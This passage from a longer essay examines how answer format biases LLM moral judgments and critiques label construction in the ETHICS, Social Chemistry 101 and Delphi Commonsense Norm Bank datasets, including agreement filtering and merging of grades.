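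This looks like the human reluctance to say "yes" to both "forbid" and "allow", but in an ordinary yes/no question a model's bias could be against the word "yes", against the option listed first, which is usually "yes", or against affirming what the question asks. The preprint *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these possibilities with 1.35 million answers from ten models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It uses twenty established dilemmas, most of them based on historical events. In each, one option breaks a moral rule or harms someone for the greater good, and the other follows the rule.

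The method starts with a pair of questions that differ by one word. One asks, "Do you APPROVE" of the harmful course, and the other asks, "Do you OPPOSE" it. The model supports the course by answering "yes" to the first question or "no" to the second. Let $p_+$ be the probability that it supports the course when "yes" means support, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" does. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

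The first quantity, $z$, measures the model's stance on the dilemma, and $b$ measures its bias towards answering "yes". Both run from −1 to 1. A model that answers "yes" to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 10% of the time has $p_+ = p_- = 0.9$. Its stance is 0.8 and its bias is 0. A model that answers "yes" to each question 20% of the time has $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.8$. Its stance is 0 and its bias is −0.6, towards "no".

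The next step is to change the order of the answers. Half of the questions end with "yes or no" and half with "no or yes". If $d_{\text{yes}}$ is the bias when "yes" comes first and $d_{\text{no}}$ the bias when "no" comes first, then

$$\text{word} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes}} + d_{\text{no}}), \qquad \text{position} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes}} - d_{\text{no}}).$$

Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" leaves a preference for one of the words unchanged, but makes a preference for the first or second answer favor the other word. The position preference therefore cancels out when the biases from the two orders are added, and remains when one is subtracted from the other. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning, its bias was −0.91 with "yes" first. Word preference accounts for −0.70 of this and position preference for −0.21, which implies a bias of −0.49 with "no" first.

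Reversing the order can't distinguish a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for affirming, so the last step replaces the words with letters. The model answers "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse. Huang combines both letter assignments with both verbs and both orders, which gives eight versions of the question. Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for a letter or a position and leaves *verdict attachment*, a preference for affirming or denying whatever the question asks.

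| Model, without reasoning | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models tended not to choose the word "yes" or the answer printed first. Their bias towards denial nearly disappeared when letters replaced the words. This also counts against the charitable explanation that they were inconsistent because they neither approved of the harmful course nor opposed it. If so, they should have denied both statements as readily in letters as in words. That kind of explanation is much more plausible for people's answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions, and testing the same combinations of words, positions and letters on human annotators could show whether it holds.

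Luna looks almost unbiased when it answers in words but is strongly biased toward the affirmative when it answers in letters. Huang warns that a researcher who only reverses the question would miss this. The warning is right for anyone who plans to use the model with other answer labels. The bias matters less if the answers will always be "yes" and "no", because it seems to be offset by a bias against the word "yes", and Luna's average answers to the two questions are consistent.

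Verdict attachment may also be narrower than its name suggests. In a supplementary experiment, Huang followed Cheung and colleagues in changing the whole question instead of only the verb, so that one question asked about the harmful course of action and the other about its alternative. Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to between +0.07 and +0.13, and these values could be due to chance. The large preference for affirming therefore depends on the words "approve" and "oppose", and is not evidence that the model affirms moral claims in general.

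### Where the bias appears

A model's bias shows up mainly on dilemmas where it has no firm view, much as a change of adjective flips the label only near the midpoint. Huang describes this with the equation

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's stance on the dilemma is $\theta$, the push from the wording is $m$, and $s$ is small for a model that switches sharply from one verdict to the other. With $m = s = 0.2$, a model that is exactly undecided supports the course 73% of the time when the wording favours it and 27% of the time when it doesn't. With a stance of 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%.

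A test of easy questions will therefore make almost any model look unbiased. Gemini 3 Flash had little average bias, but only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it, and the fitted equation indicates large, opposing effects of word and position. For GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main comparison were close calls, so its small bias is much better evidence of robustness.

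The 1.35 million answers all concern those eighteen dilemmas, so they make the result for each dilemma more precise but don't show how a model would answer others. For this reason, Huang bases the error margins on the number of dilemmas, but doesn't correct for the many comparisons. The dilemmas may also have been in the models' training data.

Reasoning reduced some of the biases. It brought Sonnet 4.5's overall bias 0.70 points closer to zero. More reasoning lowered Luna's verdict attachment from +0.42 to +0.22 but left its overall bias about the same, so measuring only the overall bias would have missed the effect.

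Huang also tried leaving out the answer list. The models described in their own words what they would do, and two other models classified each description as supporting one course, the other or neither. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and they never assigned the same answer to opposite courses. Leaving out the list avoids the tendency to answer "yes", but it changes the question, because a person can say what she would do without thinking the alternative is wrong.

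To measure each model's stance without a forced choice, Huang had the models rate both courses of action on numerical scales. These ratings were much steadier than the yes/no answers and agreed well with the free descriptions (typical correlation 0.87). But they still depended on whether the question asked how acceptable a course was, how right it was, or how far one should take it. That choice of wording accounted for about 45% of the variation between versions that were supposed to be equivalent, while whether the scale ended at 10 or 100 accounted for only 2% to 3%. Averaging over the three wordings gives a more stable number, but a dataset builder who needs a label for "wrong" can't assume that the average measures wrongness.

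## ETHICS: two-answer labels filtered for agreement

Researchers can make labels less dependent on exact wording by looking for conduct that people would condemn however they were asked. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, took roughly this approach when they built the ETHICS dataset. They asked whether conduct was *clearly* wrong, avoided topics that divide people, and discarded scenarios on which annotators disagreed. Most of the remaining labels probably reflect a consensus. But a filter based on five annotators also lets through many items on which people are divided, and the label "not clearly wrong" means less than it seems to.

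### How workers wrote and relabelled the scenarios

ETHICS has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, covering justice, virtue ethics, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The commonsense morality part has about 21,800 scenarios in which a narrator describes something they did. Each label records whether, by commonsense standards, the narrator clearly should not have done it.

About 10,000 of these scenarios are one or two sentences long. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test wrote them in pairs. The narrator does something clearly wrong in only one scenario of each pair. The workers had to word the two scenarios almost alike, so that a model couldn't guess the label from the topic. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues note that it is usually acceptable to take a loose penny found in the street, but not cash from a wallet found there.

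The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They also assumed ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason. This removes one common reason for answering "it depends", namely missing facts. Five other workers then relabelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it if at least four of the five agreed.

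### What "not clearly wrong" leaves open

"Not clearly wrong" covers admirable and trivial conduct, as "not wrong" would, but also conduct that people find hard to judge. The two answers are therefore not opposites in the way that "wrong" and "right" are.

Even a contested item, such as the white lie about the party, can meet the four-in-five standard. If the ten annotators must say whether the lie is clearly wrong, at most the two who think it is wrong will say yes, so the count will be at least 8 to 2 for "not clearly wrong". The annotators do agree that the lie is not clearly wrong, but half of them agree because they are undecided. When the same ten had to choose between "wrong" and "acceptable", the count was 7 to 3 for "wrong".

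So "clearly wrong" is the more informative of the two labels. But when Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early large language model, on the short scenarios, their prompt dropped "clearly" and used the labels "wrong" and "not wrong". The Moral Scenarios part of MMLU, a general test of language models also led by Hendrycks, omits the word from its answers too. According to *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), it asks whether the narrator does something "clearly morally wrong, according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020", but the possible answers are "Wrong" and "Not wrong". The question does at least specify whose standards apply, and as of what year.

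### What four out of five can hide

Suppose a share $p$ of the population would call a scenario clearly wrong, and five people drawn at random relabel it. The scenario passes if four or five of them give the same answer, whichever answer that is. The probability of this is

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 5p(1-p)^4 + (1-p)^5.$$

The first two terms are the chance that the scenario passes as "clearly wrong", and the last two are the chance that it passes as "not clearly wrong". The total is 0.56 if the population splits 70/30 and 0.375 if it splits 50/50. Each surviving item has at least 80% apparent agreement, and its label does not show that the population was divided.

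The items that pass the filter show more agreement than people actually have about them, because chance helped select them. When people are evenly split on an item, two people drawn at random give the same answer half the time. But among the evenly split items that pass, pairs of the five recorded answers match 67% of the time on average. About one in eighteen of the items that pass with a 70/30 split in the population also carries the minority's label, because the five people happened to come mostly from the minority.

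More annotators make the filter much stricter, even if the threshold stays at 80%.

| Split in the population | 5 annotators, 4 must agree | 10 annotators, 8 must agree | 20 annotators, 16 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 98% pass | 99% pass | over 99% pass |
| 80/20 | 74% | 68% | 63% |
| 70/30 | 56% | 38% | 24% |
| 50/50 | 37.5% | 11% | 1% |

The number of contested items in the dataset depends on how many were in the original pool. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 scenarios, 800 split 95/5, 100 split 70/30 and 100 split 50/50. If the filter keeps scenarios on which at least four of five annotators agree, about 875 remain, and the two contested groups make up 11% of them, down from 20% before filtering. With ten annotators and the same 80% threshold, they would make up 6%.

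The original pool for ETHICS may have been cleaner than this, since its writers were trying to produce clear cases. This is hard to check because Hendrycks and colleagues report how many examples each part has after cleaning but not how many the filter removed, and they state in their datasheet (a standard form describing a dataset) that they did not save the raw data. A high rejection rate would have suggested that the writers had misjudged what other people find clear.

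The filter may also have been stricter than the formula implies. The paper requires at least four of the five to agree, which could mean agreeing with one another or with the writer. If they had to agree with the writer, only 19% of 50/50 items would pass. A 70/30 item would pass 53% of the time if the writer shared the majority's view and 3% if she didn't.

The other parts of ETHICS have different rules. In the virtue part, three workers judged whether a character trait fitted a scenario, and all three had to agree. This is stricter than requiring four out of five, even though it uses fewer people. It would pass 37% of 70/30 items and 25% of 50/50 items. In the utilitarianism part, seven workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were, and a majority had to support the writer's ranking. For a single pair of scenarios, this filters out little. A pair on which people are evenly divided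 passes half the time, and a 70/30 pair passes 87% of the time if the writer sides with the majority.

Experience with other tasks suggests this is a practical problem. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) collected new answers for two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. Each example's original label was the majority choice of five annotators. For a noticeable share of the examples, the new majority chose a different label.

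### The hard test set

A later step may have concentrated doubtful labels in the Hard Test set. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a harder test, without items a model can answer from superficial cues. They repeatedly trained two small models on most of the data and measured how badly the models did on the rest. The items with the worst results became the Hard Test set. The ordinary Test set is a sample of the remaining items, which went through a second round of cleaning for consensus.

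A model does badly on an item if the surface of the text is misleading, the kind of difficulty the researchers were looking for. It also does badly if it has learned the usual verdict but the item's label happens to record the opposite. RoBERTa-large, one of the stronger models in the paper, scored 90.4% on the ordinary commonsense test and 63.4% on the hard one. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the drop to their selection of difficult items, but some of it could come from disputed labels. Relabelling a few hundred of the hard items with more annotators would show how much.

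### Upvotes in place of annotators

The other 11,000 or so commonsense scenarios run from one to six paragraphs and come from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask strangers to judge them. The researchers removed highly political and sexual posts and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement on the verdict.

If the votes came from 100 independent people, this filter would be far stricter than four out of five. A post that split voters 70/30 would pass less than once in a billion tries, and one that split them 90/10 would pass only 6% of the time. Forum users also vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, not whether he was clearly in the wrong, so 95% agreement on "not wrong" leaves much less room for doubtful cases than the short scenarios do.

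However, the votes are not independent. The researchers added the upvotes on each comment with a clear verdict to that verdict's total. One user can upvote several comments, and users see the comments and their scores before they vote. They may also upvote a comment because it is funny. If three comments clearing the poster have 60, 30 and 8 upvotes and one comment blaming him has 2, the post reaches 98% agreement, although only four people wrote a verdict.

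Downvotes can hide dissent. In the rare cases when a verdict's total was negative, the researchers counted it as zero. A total can be negative only if downvotes are subtracted from upvotes. So if 40 people upvote the only comment blaming the poster and 45 downvote it, that verdict counts as zero, and the post can reach 100% agreement.

Comments that ask for more information give no clear verdict, so they presumably didn't count either. *Scruples* (2020), another dataset based on Reddit stories, keeps this answer. Its five possible verdicts include "no one" and "more info", and it stores how often people gave each one. Under the ETHICS rule, a post could pass with 96 upvotes for one verdict and 4 for the other, even if 300 people had upvoted requests for details.

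Hendrycks and colleagues also published about 1,000 Reddit scenarios on which users were split, with 40% to 60% of the votes for each side. These are labeled "ambiguous" and have no verdict. In one, a man accepts a promotion that will keep him in town for at least ten years, without asking his girlfriend, who wants to move away. The ambiguous scenarios are a useful addition to the ones with near-unanimous verdicts, but posts with between 60% and 95% agreement appear in neither collection.

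### A test of uncontroversial morality

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test whether language models knew basic, widely shared moral judgments, and they did not claim to have sampled moral questions in general. They describe the dataset's examples as "*not* ambiguous moral dilemmas", and in the datasheet they say ETHICS shouldn't be used for dilemmas or for scenarios that divide people. They also published the filter's thresholds, which makes it possible to criticize the filter.

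Filtering for agreement is sensible for a test, which needs an answer key. It would be unfair to mark a model wrong for taking one side of a question on which people are evenly divided. The clear cases are also worth testing, because a system's opinions on mercy killing are of little interest if it can't tell that taking cash from a lost wallet is wrong. The test was still hard enough to be useful. In 2020, GPT-3 gave the expected answer to 73.3% of the ordinary commonsense items and 66.0% of the hard ones, when guessing would have given 50%.

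Hendrycks and colleagues also used the ambiguous scenarios to test whether models could detect disagreement. They measured how often a model was less certain about a randomly chosen ambiguous scenario than about a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 50%, and the three models they tested scored 56%, 58% and 69%. The researchers reported that models that had learned clear verdicts were poor at detecting when a scenario had no clear verdict. This is a good reason not to treat the main score as a general measure of moral judgment.

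Their defence is weaker for the contested items that a five-person filter lets through. The researchers aimed to exclude such items, so any that remain are flaws by their own standard. The phrase "shared human values" in the paper's title is also too broad for verdicts from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that researchers who talk about values have to say whose values they mean, and the MMLU question does this in a few words.

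### What later annotators made of the labels

To estimate the influence of culture, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking annotators from India relabel each short scenario in the ordinary commonsense test. The Indian annotators' majority label matched the original 93.9% of the time, with ties broken at random. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than moral disagreement.

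This figure measures how often the majority answer matches the label, which can be high even when individuals often disagree. Suppose that on every item, 74% of Indian annotators agree with the original label. The majority of ten annotators would then match the label about 94% of the time. The same figure would result if everyone agreed with the label on 94% of the items and everyone disagreed with it on the rest. The researchers had ten answers per item, so they could have reported which case was closer to the truth. The comparison also used items that had been through the second round of cleaning, and it left out the Reddit stories.

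In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the virtue, deontology and utilitarianism parts. They disagreed with the labels of 19% of the utilitarianism pairs, and thought 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context.

The 19% figure is uncertain by about eight points either way, but it is not surprising, because this part of the dataset has the loosest filter. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin describe their labels as more expert than the crowdworkers'. That is doubtful here, because the original workers had to say which scenario a typical American would find more pleasant, and philosophers have no special authority on that. Their better objection is that utilitarians in general don't want to maximize pleasantness, so even perfect labels would not test utilitarianism.

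They also found that 18% of the deontology prompts could be answered from knowledge of what is physically impossible. If someone asks you to mow the lawn and you reply that you don't have one, everybody will accept the excuse because they know you can't mow a lawn that doesn't exist. Factual questions with obvious answers pass an agreement filter more easily than moral questions, so filtering can raise the share of items that involve no moral judgment.

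*Agreement Is Not Alignment* reports the most recent re-annotation, which covers all five parts. It used 100 items from each part, and three people from a pool of five relabeled every item. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 88.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.755. With three people and two possible answers, that agreement rate means about 18% of the items were not unanimous.

This suggests that most of the consensus in ETHICS is real, but it doesn't rule out a substantial number of contested items. In the invented pool of 1,000, fresh annotators would have an agreement rate of about 0.87 on the surviving items, even though 11% of those items were contested. The 500 items are not a random sample. The researchers passed over many originals as too shallow and looked for ones that required moral thought, which may have made disagreement more common. All five annotators had a broadly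 Central European background.

The study kept the original two-answer format and doesn't report how often the new majority matched the original label, which is the figure a user of ETHICS most needs. Of the three checks, only the one by Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin recorded which items needed more context, and it left out the commonsense morality items. So none of the checks shows how often annotators were undecided about those items but had to choose one of the two answers.

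### From "not clearly wrong" to "acceptable"

In ETHICS, a label of "clearly wrong" is good evidence that most English-speaking annotators in three countries would condemn the act in ordinary circumstances, and "not clearly wrong" is good evidence that most of them would not call it clearly wrong. The labels don't show how bad an act was or why. They also can't be used to measure how often people disagree about everyday conduct, because the filter removed the items on which annotators disagreed.

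Later researchers have sometimes asked for more. Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, used ETHICS to compare ways of prompting language models, and renamed the two answers "Unacceptable" and "Acceptable". People who hesitated to call an act clearly wrong thus appear to have approved of it. As the experiments with "forbid" and "allow" showed, declining to condemn something and accepting it are different answers. (ETHICS items have also gone into a larger collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank.)

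GPT-4.1 had the best result in their comparison, at 96%. At that level, the quality of the labels starts to limit what we can learn from the score. In the invented pool, even a model that always gave the population's majority verdict would score only about 97.5%, because chance decided some of the labels. Two models that score 95% and 96% may differ only by luck on disputed items.

Thomas and colleagues combine accuracy on ETHICS with two other results into a "Moral Competence Score". They say their tasks test agreement with dataset labels, not whether a model has moral understanding of its own, but the score's name suggests otherwise. One of the other results is from *Scruples*, where the highest accuracy was only 66%. *Scruples* has longer stories and five possible verdicts, so a lower score was to be expected. Still, a model that scores almost perfectly on two-answer items filtered for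 agreement can be far less reliable at predicting what people say about unfiltered disputes.

A dataset builder can select clear cases and still include ambiguous ones. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) had annotators judge whether one of two actions was clearly preferable, and kept 687 scenarios after removing those the annotators found ambiguous. It also included 680 scenarios deliberately written and generated to be highly ambiguous. This design still leaves out moderately contested scenarios. Publishing every annotator's answer to every item, including rejected items, would let later users choose their own agreement threshold.

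## Social Chemistry and the Commonsense Norm Bank: five grades reduced to two

ETHICS recorded only whether people thought conduct was clearly wrong. Social Chemistry 101, a dataset from the same year, has five grades, from "very bad" to "very good", and an estimate of how many people would agree with each judgment. But for most items, one worker wrote the judgment and one worker graded it, so agreement between graders can't be measured. Four of the dataset's five authors and several colleagues then used it to train Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts. They reduced the five grades to three classes and, for some results, to two.

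### How workers wrote and graded the rules

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) started with 104,000 one-sentence situations. Most were titles of Reddit posts or Dear Abby advice columns, and the rest came from short stories about everyday life. Workers on Mechanical Turk read a situation and wrote one to five *rules of thumb* that it brought to mind. Each rule had to combine an action with a judgment, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." The project collected 292,000 rules.

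The rules written for one situation could conflict. For someone who wants to uninvite a friend from their wedding, workers wrote both that people who pay for a celebration may invite whoever they want and that withdrawing an invitation is tacky. Separate rules preserve this conflict, which a single verdict on the whole situation would have hidden, but they don't show which consideration people think should take priority.

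Forbes and colleagues told the workers to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old. The collection therefore probably leans towards rules most people accept, although nobody removed the controversial ones.

Workers then separated each rule into its action and its judgment, and graded the action. The researchers illustrated the grades with slashing someone's tires ("very bad"), littering ("bad"), wearing clothes ("expected/OK"), driving a friend to the airport ("good") and buying groceries for a struggling neighbour ("very good").

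Forbes and colleagues asked workers to record the judgment in each rule, whether or not they shared it, so these grades don't show what the workers themselves thought. Someone who sees nothing wrong with running a blender at 5am should still have graded it "bad", because the rule is that it's rude. The researchers wanted to keep controversial opinions intact, and they expected workers to mark their disagreement by giving a low estimate of how many people would agree. But a worker who rejects a rule and knows that almost everybody accepts it has no way to record her own view.

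The middle grade is also awkward because it combines conduct that society expects, such as turning up to work on time, with conduct that is merely OK. People *should* do the first but only *may* do the second. The grade isn't an option for undecided workers either, since a worker who can't decide about an action has no reason to call it normal.

### A guess about agreement

Workers estimated what portion of people would probably agree with the rule, and then what portion would agree with the grade for the action. They could choose under 1%, about 5–25%, about 50%, about 75–90%, or over 90%. These ranges made answering easier but left gaps, so a worker who thought that 65% of people would agree had no accurate option.

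An estimate of agreement is one person's belief about other people, whereas measuring agreement requires asking them. Suppose a worker reads the rule "It's wrong to lie to get out of a party" and estimates that 75–90% would agree. Of our ten annotators, seven called the white lie wrong when they had two answers to choose from, and two did when they could say "it depends". The worker can't know which figure to predict, because the question specifies neither the answer options nor the group of people.

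Workers completed 365,000 of these breakdowns for the 292,000 rules, an average of 1.25 per rule. The average is above 1 partly because 400 of the rules each went to fifty workers. Almost all the other rules have only one worker's guess.

### What fifty estimates show

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, used those 400 rules to compare people with eleven language models. A hundred people had taken part, fifty of them on any one rule. The researchers examined only the estimates of how many people would agree with the rule, and found that Krippendorff's alpha for the human answers was −0.032. (With fifty answers to every rule, alpha can't fall below about −0.02, so either some answers were missing or the calculation contains a slip. The true value must be close to zero in any case.)

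An alpha near zero means that two people's estimates for the same rule are no more alike than their estimates for different rules. The estimates can still often match. If most people answered "75–90%" whatever the rule, alpha would be about zero, like kappa for the two annotators who never read the items. Rules written to explain basic good behaviour may well have produced something like this. Either way, most rules have only one worker's estimate, which is a poor guide to which rules are more controversial than others.

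Galarnyk and colleagues also note that people often overestimate how widely others share their opinions. Forbes and colleagues analysed the same 400 rules and found that women, city dwellers and people in Democratic-leaning states tended to give slightly higher estimates. The grades hardly varied with who gave them, as we would expect if workers were transcribing.

None of this shows how much people disagreed about the conduct. The fifty grades for each rule couldn't show it either, because workers who transcribe the rule correctly will give the same grade even if they disagree about the conduct. To measure that disagreement, researchers would have to ask fifty people for their own verdicts.

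To compare people with models, Galarnyk and colleagues reduced the fifty estimates for each rule to the most common one and counted how many steps away the model's answer was. If 26 people answered "50%" and 24 answered "over 90%", a model that gave the second answer would be two steps off, even though nearly half the people had given it. Galarnyk and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores such variation.

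### From five grades to three classes

In *Delphi*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined Social Chemistry with material from four other datasets to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples, which they used to train an 11-billion-parameter model, also called Delphi. In the main part of the collection, every action is labeled good, discretionary or bad. Presumably, Social Chemistry's "very bad" was merged into "bad", "very good" was merged into "good", and "expected/OK" became "discretionary".

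The collection is large partly because it repeats each judgment in several forms. An action from Social Chemistry can appear alone, as a question, with the situation that inspired the rule, or as a question that includes the situation. If every action appears in all the forms available for its source, the 1.16 million examples in the main part come from about 290,000 judgments.

Social Chemistry supplies 83% of that part. The rest comes from datasets with only two labels, which Jiang and colleagues had to fit into the same system.

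| Source | Original label | Treatment in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, short scenarios that passed its agreement filter | not clearly wrong | "It's good", in the published example |
| Moral Stories, in which workers wrote a moral and an immoral action for the same situation | moral action | good |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus, a set of online posts | not offensive or lewd | apparently good |

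In the ETHICS example "I used the food with permission", annotators had agreed only that the action wasn't clearly wrong, but the Norm Bank recorded their answer as praise. This is a bigger change than the later benchmark made when it renamed the same label "Acceptable".

The word "discretionary" causes a similar shift. Jiang and colleagues define it as a neutral class for decisions that are up to the individual. But the first version of Delphi responded to "Feeding your cat" with "It's expected" and put the action in the discretionary class. Few people think that feeding a cat is up to its owner. The ambiguity of Social Chemistry's middle grade thus led Delphi to classify an obligation as optional.

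Another part of the Norm Bank contains 478,000 statements for Delphi to accept or reject. Jiang and colleagues made these from the rules of thumb and automatically reversed versions of them. For example, "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" is labeled "yes", and "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" is labeled "no". The researchers describe the task as predicting whether "general society" would agree with a statement. But they don't mention the estimates of agreement when they explain how they made the labels, so each label for society's view seems to come from one worker's rule.

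One worker wrote the rule "It's okay to have an abortion", which Forbes and colleagues used as their example of a statement that divides people about evenly. Under the conversion, the correct response would be "yes". Delphi scored 98.0% on statements converted this way, when always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. It had evidently learned to predict which version a worker had written. The score doesn't show that 98% of the labels match what most people think, much less that people agree about them.

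### Merging "good" with "discretionary"

For the main part, Jiang and colleagues report accuracy on the three classes and again after merging "good" with "discretionary". They explain that the boundary between these two classes is often unclear. For example, eating apples is good but has little moral significance, so "discretionary" is also reasonable, whereas "bad" is plainly wrong. The table gives the results on their validation data.

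| | Three classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4% | 93.5% |
| GPT-3, shown 30 examples | 49.9% | 68.9% |
| Always the most common answer | 40.6% | 66.1% |

On the separate test data, Delphi scored 79.6% and 92.7%.

Merging "good" and "discretionary" reduced Delphi's errors from 19.6% of the examples to 6.5%. The 13.1-point difference must come from examples in which Delphi confused the two classes, so this confusion accounted for about two-thirds of its errors. The two-class figure is the fairer measure of Delphi if all of these examples were like the apples, but if some were like the cat, it omits real failures to distinguish what people must do from what they may do.

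The two-class task is also easier, as the bottom row shows. Answering "not bad" every time would have scored 66.1%, only 2.8 points below GPT-3's 68.9%. Delphi did better by this comparison, covering 67% of the distance between the bottom row and a perfect score with three classes and 81% with two.

Merging classes can change a label more when many people judge the same action. Suppose 40% of a large crowd call an action good, 35% call it discretionary and 25% call it bad. The table compares keeping all three classes with merging two of them. As before, $S$ is the agreement rate corrected for the number of classes.

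| Classes | Most common answer | Share | Agreement rate | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, discretionary, bad | good | 40% | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Not bad, bad | not bad | 75% | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Good, not good | not good | 60% | 0.52 | 0.04 |

With three classes, "good" gets a plurality of 40%, and people agree barely more than they would by guessing. The first merger turns the same answers into a 75% majority for "not bad". The second also produces a majority, but for a label that sounds much less favourable. Both labels are true of this crowd, but a user who sees only "not bad, 75%" will think people agreed more than they did.

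Merging answers before counting them can reverse the label. If 40% of annotators say "bad", 35% "discretionary" and 25% "good", the most common answer is "bad", but merging the last two first makes "not bad" the most common, with 60%. This couldn't happen in the two-class results for Delphi, because each example already had a single label before merging, and "bad" stayed "bad". A dataset builder with several answers per item has to decide whether to merge before or after counting, and should report which.

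### Majority against mean

Grades also raise a problem that two-way labels avoid, because the majority and the mean can point in opposite directions. Suppose a student reports her best friend for cheating in an exam. Ten annotators rate this from −3 (very wrong) to +3 (very good), so negative numbers now mean disapproval, unlike in the white-lie example. Six of them think it was slightly disloyal and choose −1. Four admire her courage and choose +3. The majority says that she did something wrong, but the mean is

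$$\frac{6\times(-1)+4\times 3}{10}=+0.6,$$

which is on the approving side. A scale from −2 to +2, like the one Forbes and colleagues used in their graphs, has the same problem. If the four admirers choose +2, the mean is +0.2.

The majority label ignores how strongly people feel. The mean reflects this only if the numbers assigned to the grades measure it. If the admirers' grade counts for $k$ points instead of 3, the mean is $(4k-6)/10$, which is positive only if $k$ is greater than 1.5. The admirers called the student's conduct very good without saying that this was three times as far from neutral as "slightly wrong", so a researcher who spaced the grades differently could get the opposite label from the same ten answers.

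Forbes and colleagues were aware of the problem. In some of their graphs, they multiply the grade (−2 to +2) by the estimated agreement (0 to 4), but they warn in a footnote that treating ordered grades as numbers in this way is only for illustration. The warning is needed because very different rules can get the same score. A rule that calls something "very bad" but that almost nobody agrees with gets $-2\times 0=0$. A rule about wearing clothes that almost everybody agrees with also gets 0, because its grade, "expected", counts as 0.

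The median, the middle rating when all ten are in order, depends only on the order of the grades. For the student it is −1, on the same side as the majority. But to show that most people mildly disapproved and the rest strongly approved, a dataset needs the number of people who chose each grade, not just a single summary number. These counts take up very little space.

### When two answers are enough

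One reasonable argument for coarse labels is that people may use the points of a scale differently. Two annotators may be equally annoyed by littering, but one grades it "bad" because she reserves "very bad" for violence, while the other uses "very bad" for anything that annoys him. They disagree only about the scale, and merging the two grades removes that disagreement. So when merging raises agreement, some of the increase may come from removing noise rather than from hiding real differences in judgment.

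Many decisions also have only two outcomes. For example, a moderator either removes a comment or leaves it up, whether it is mildly or extremely offensive. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi further to detect hate speech, which required only the labels "hate" and "not hate".

Another application, which used Delphi to choose among possible continuations of a story, did need the middle class. It subtracted Delphi's score for "bad" from its score for "good", so a continuation in which a character does something kind ranks above one in which he does nothing of moral interest. Scores for only "bad" and "not bad" would give no reason to prefer the first. The right number of classes thus depends on how people will use the labels, which dataset builders often can't know in advance.

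A good reason to collect more grades than anyone currently needs is that researchers can merge five grades into two later but can't undo the merge if they only collected two. The main argument against it is that choosing among five grades may take annotators longer and so cost more.

Merging five grades afterwards may not give the same result as asking a two-answer question. An annotator who would choose "expected/OK" on the five-grade scale must pick "good" or "bad" when those are the only answers, and the researcher can't assume that she would pick "good". In the kidney experiment, neither dropping the coin-flip answers nor splitting them equally reproduced the votes of people who had to choose a patient. Researchers could run the same kind of experiment here by randomly assigning annotators to a two-answer or a five-grade question about the same items, merging the grades, and comparing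 the shares of "good" and "bad" answers. Matching shares would suggest that the two-answer question loses only the strength of people's judgments, while different shares would suggest that it also changes which side people take.

### Allergies, coffee and moral judgment

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, their response to the first version of the Delphi paper, that Delphi's data mix moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which reflects a religious rule. Even an ordinary question can be ambiguous in this way. Someone who asks "Should I do my homework?" may want to know what the rules require, what will help her reach her goals, or what she would enjoy.

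The three classes make the mixture of moral and nonmoral judgments harder to see. In the first version of the paper, Delphi classed mowing the lawn when there's no grass, cleaning a toilet bowl with a shirt, and helping a friend with stolen money as "bad". The first is pointless, the second is unsanitary, and only the third is clearly immoral. Delphi also gives a short text verdict, such as "It's unsanitary", which preserves part of the difference. The class alone does not, so accuracy on the classes can't show whether Delphi can distinguish immoral actions from pointless or unsanitary ones.

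Some of this was avoidable. Workers on Social Chemistry had marked whether each rule concerned morality, social norms, advice, or just how things are, as in "It is nice to be tall." Forbes and colleagues suggest that later users might filter the rules by these categories. Jiang and colleagues don't include the categories in their list of the parts of Social Chemistry they used to train Delphi.

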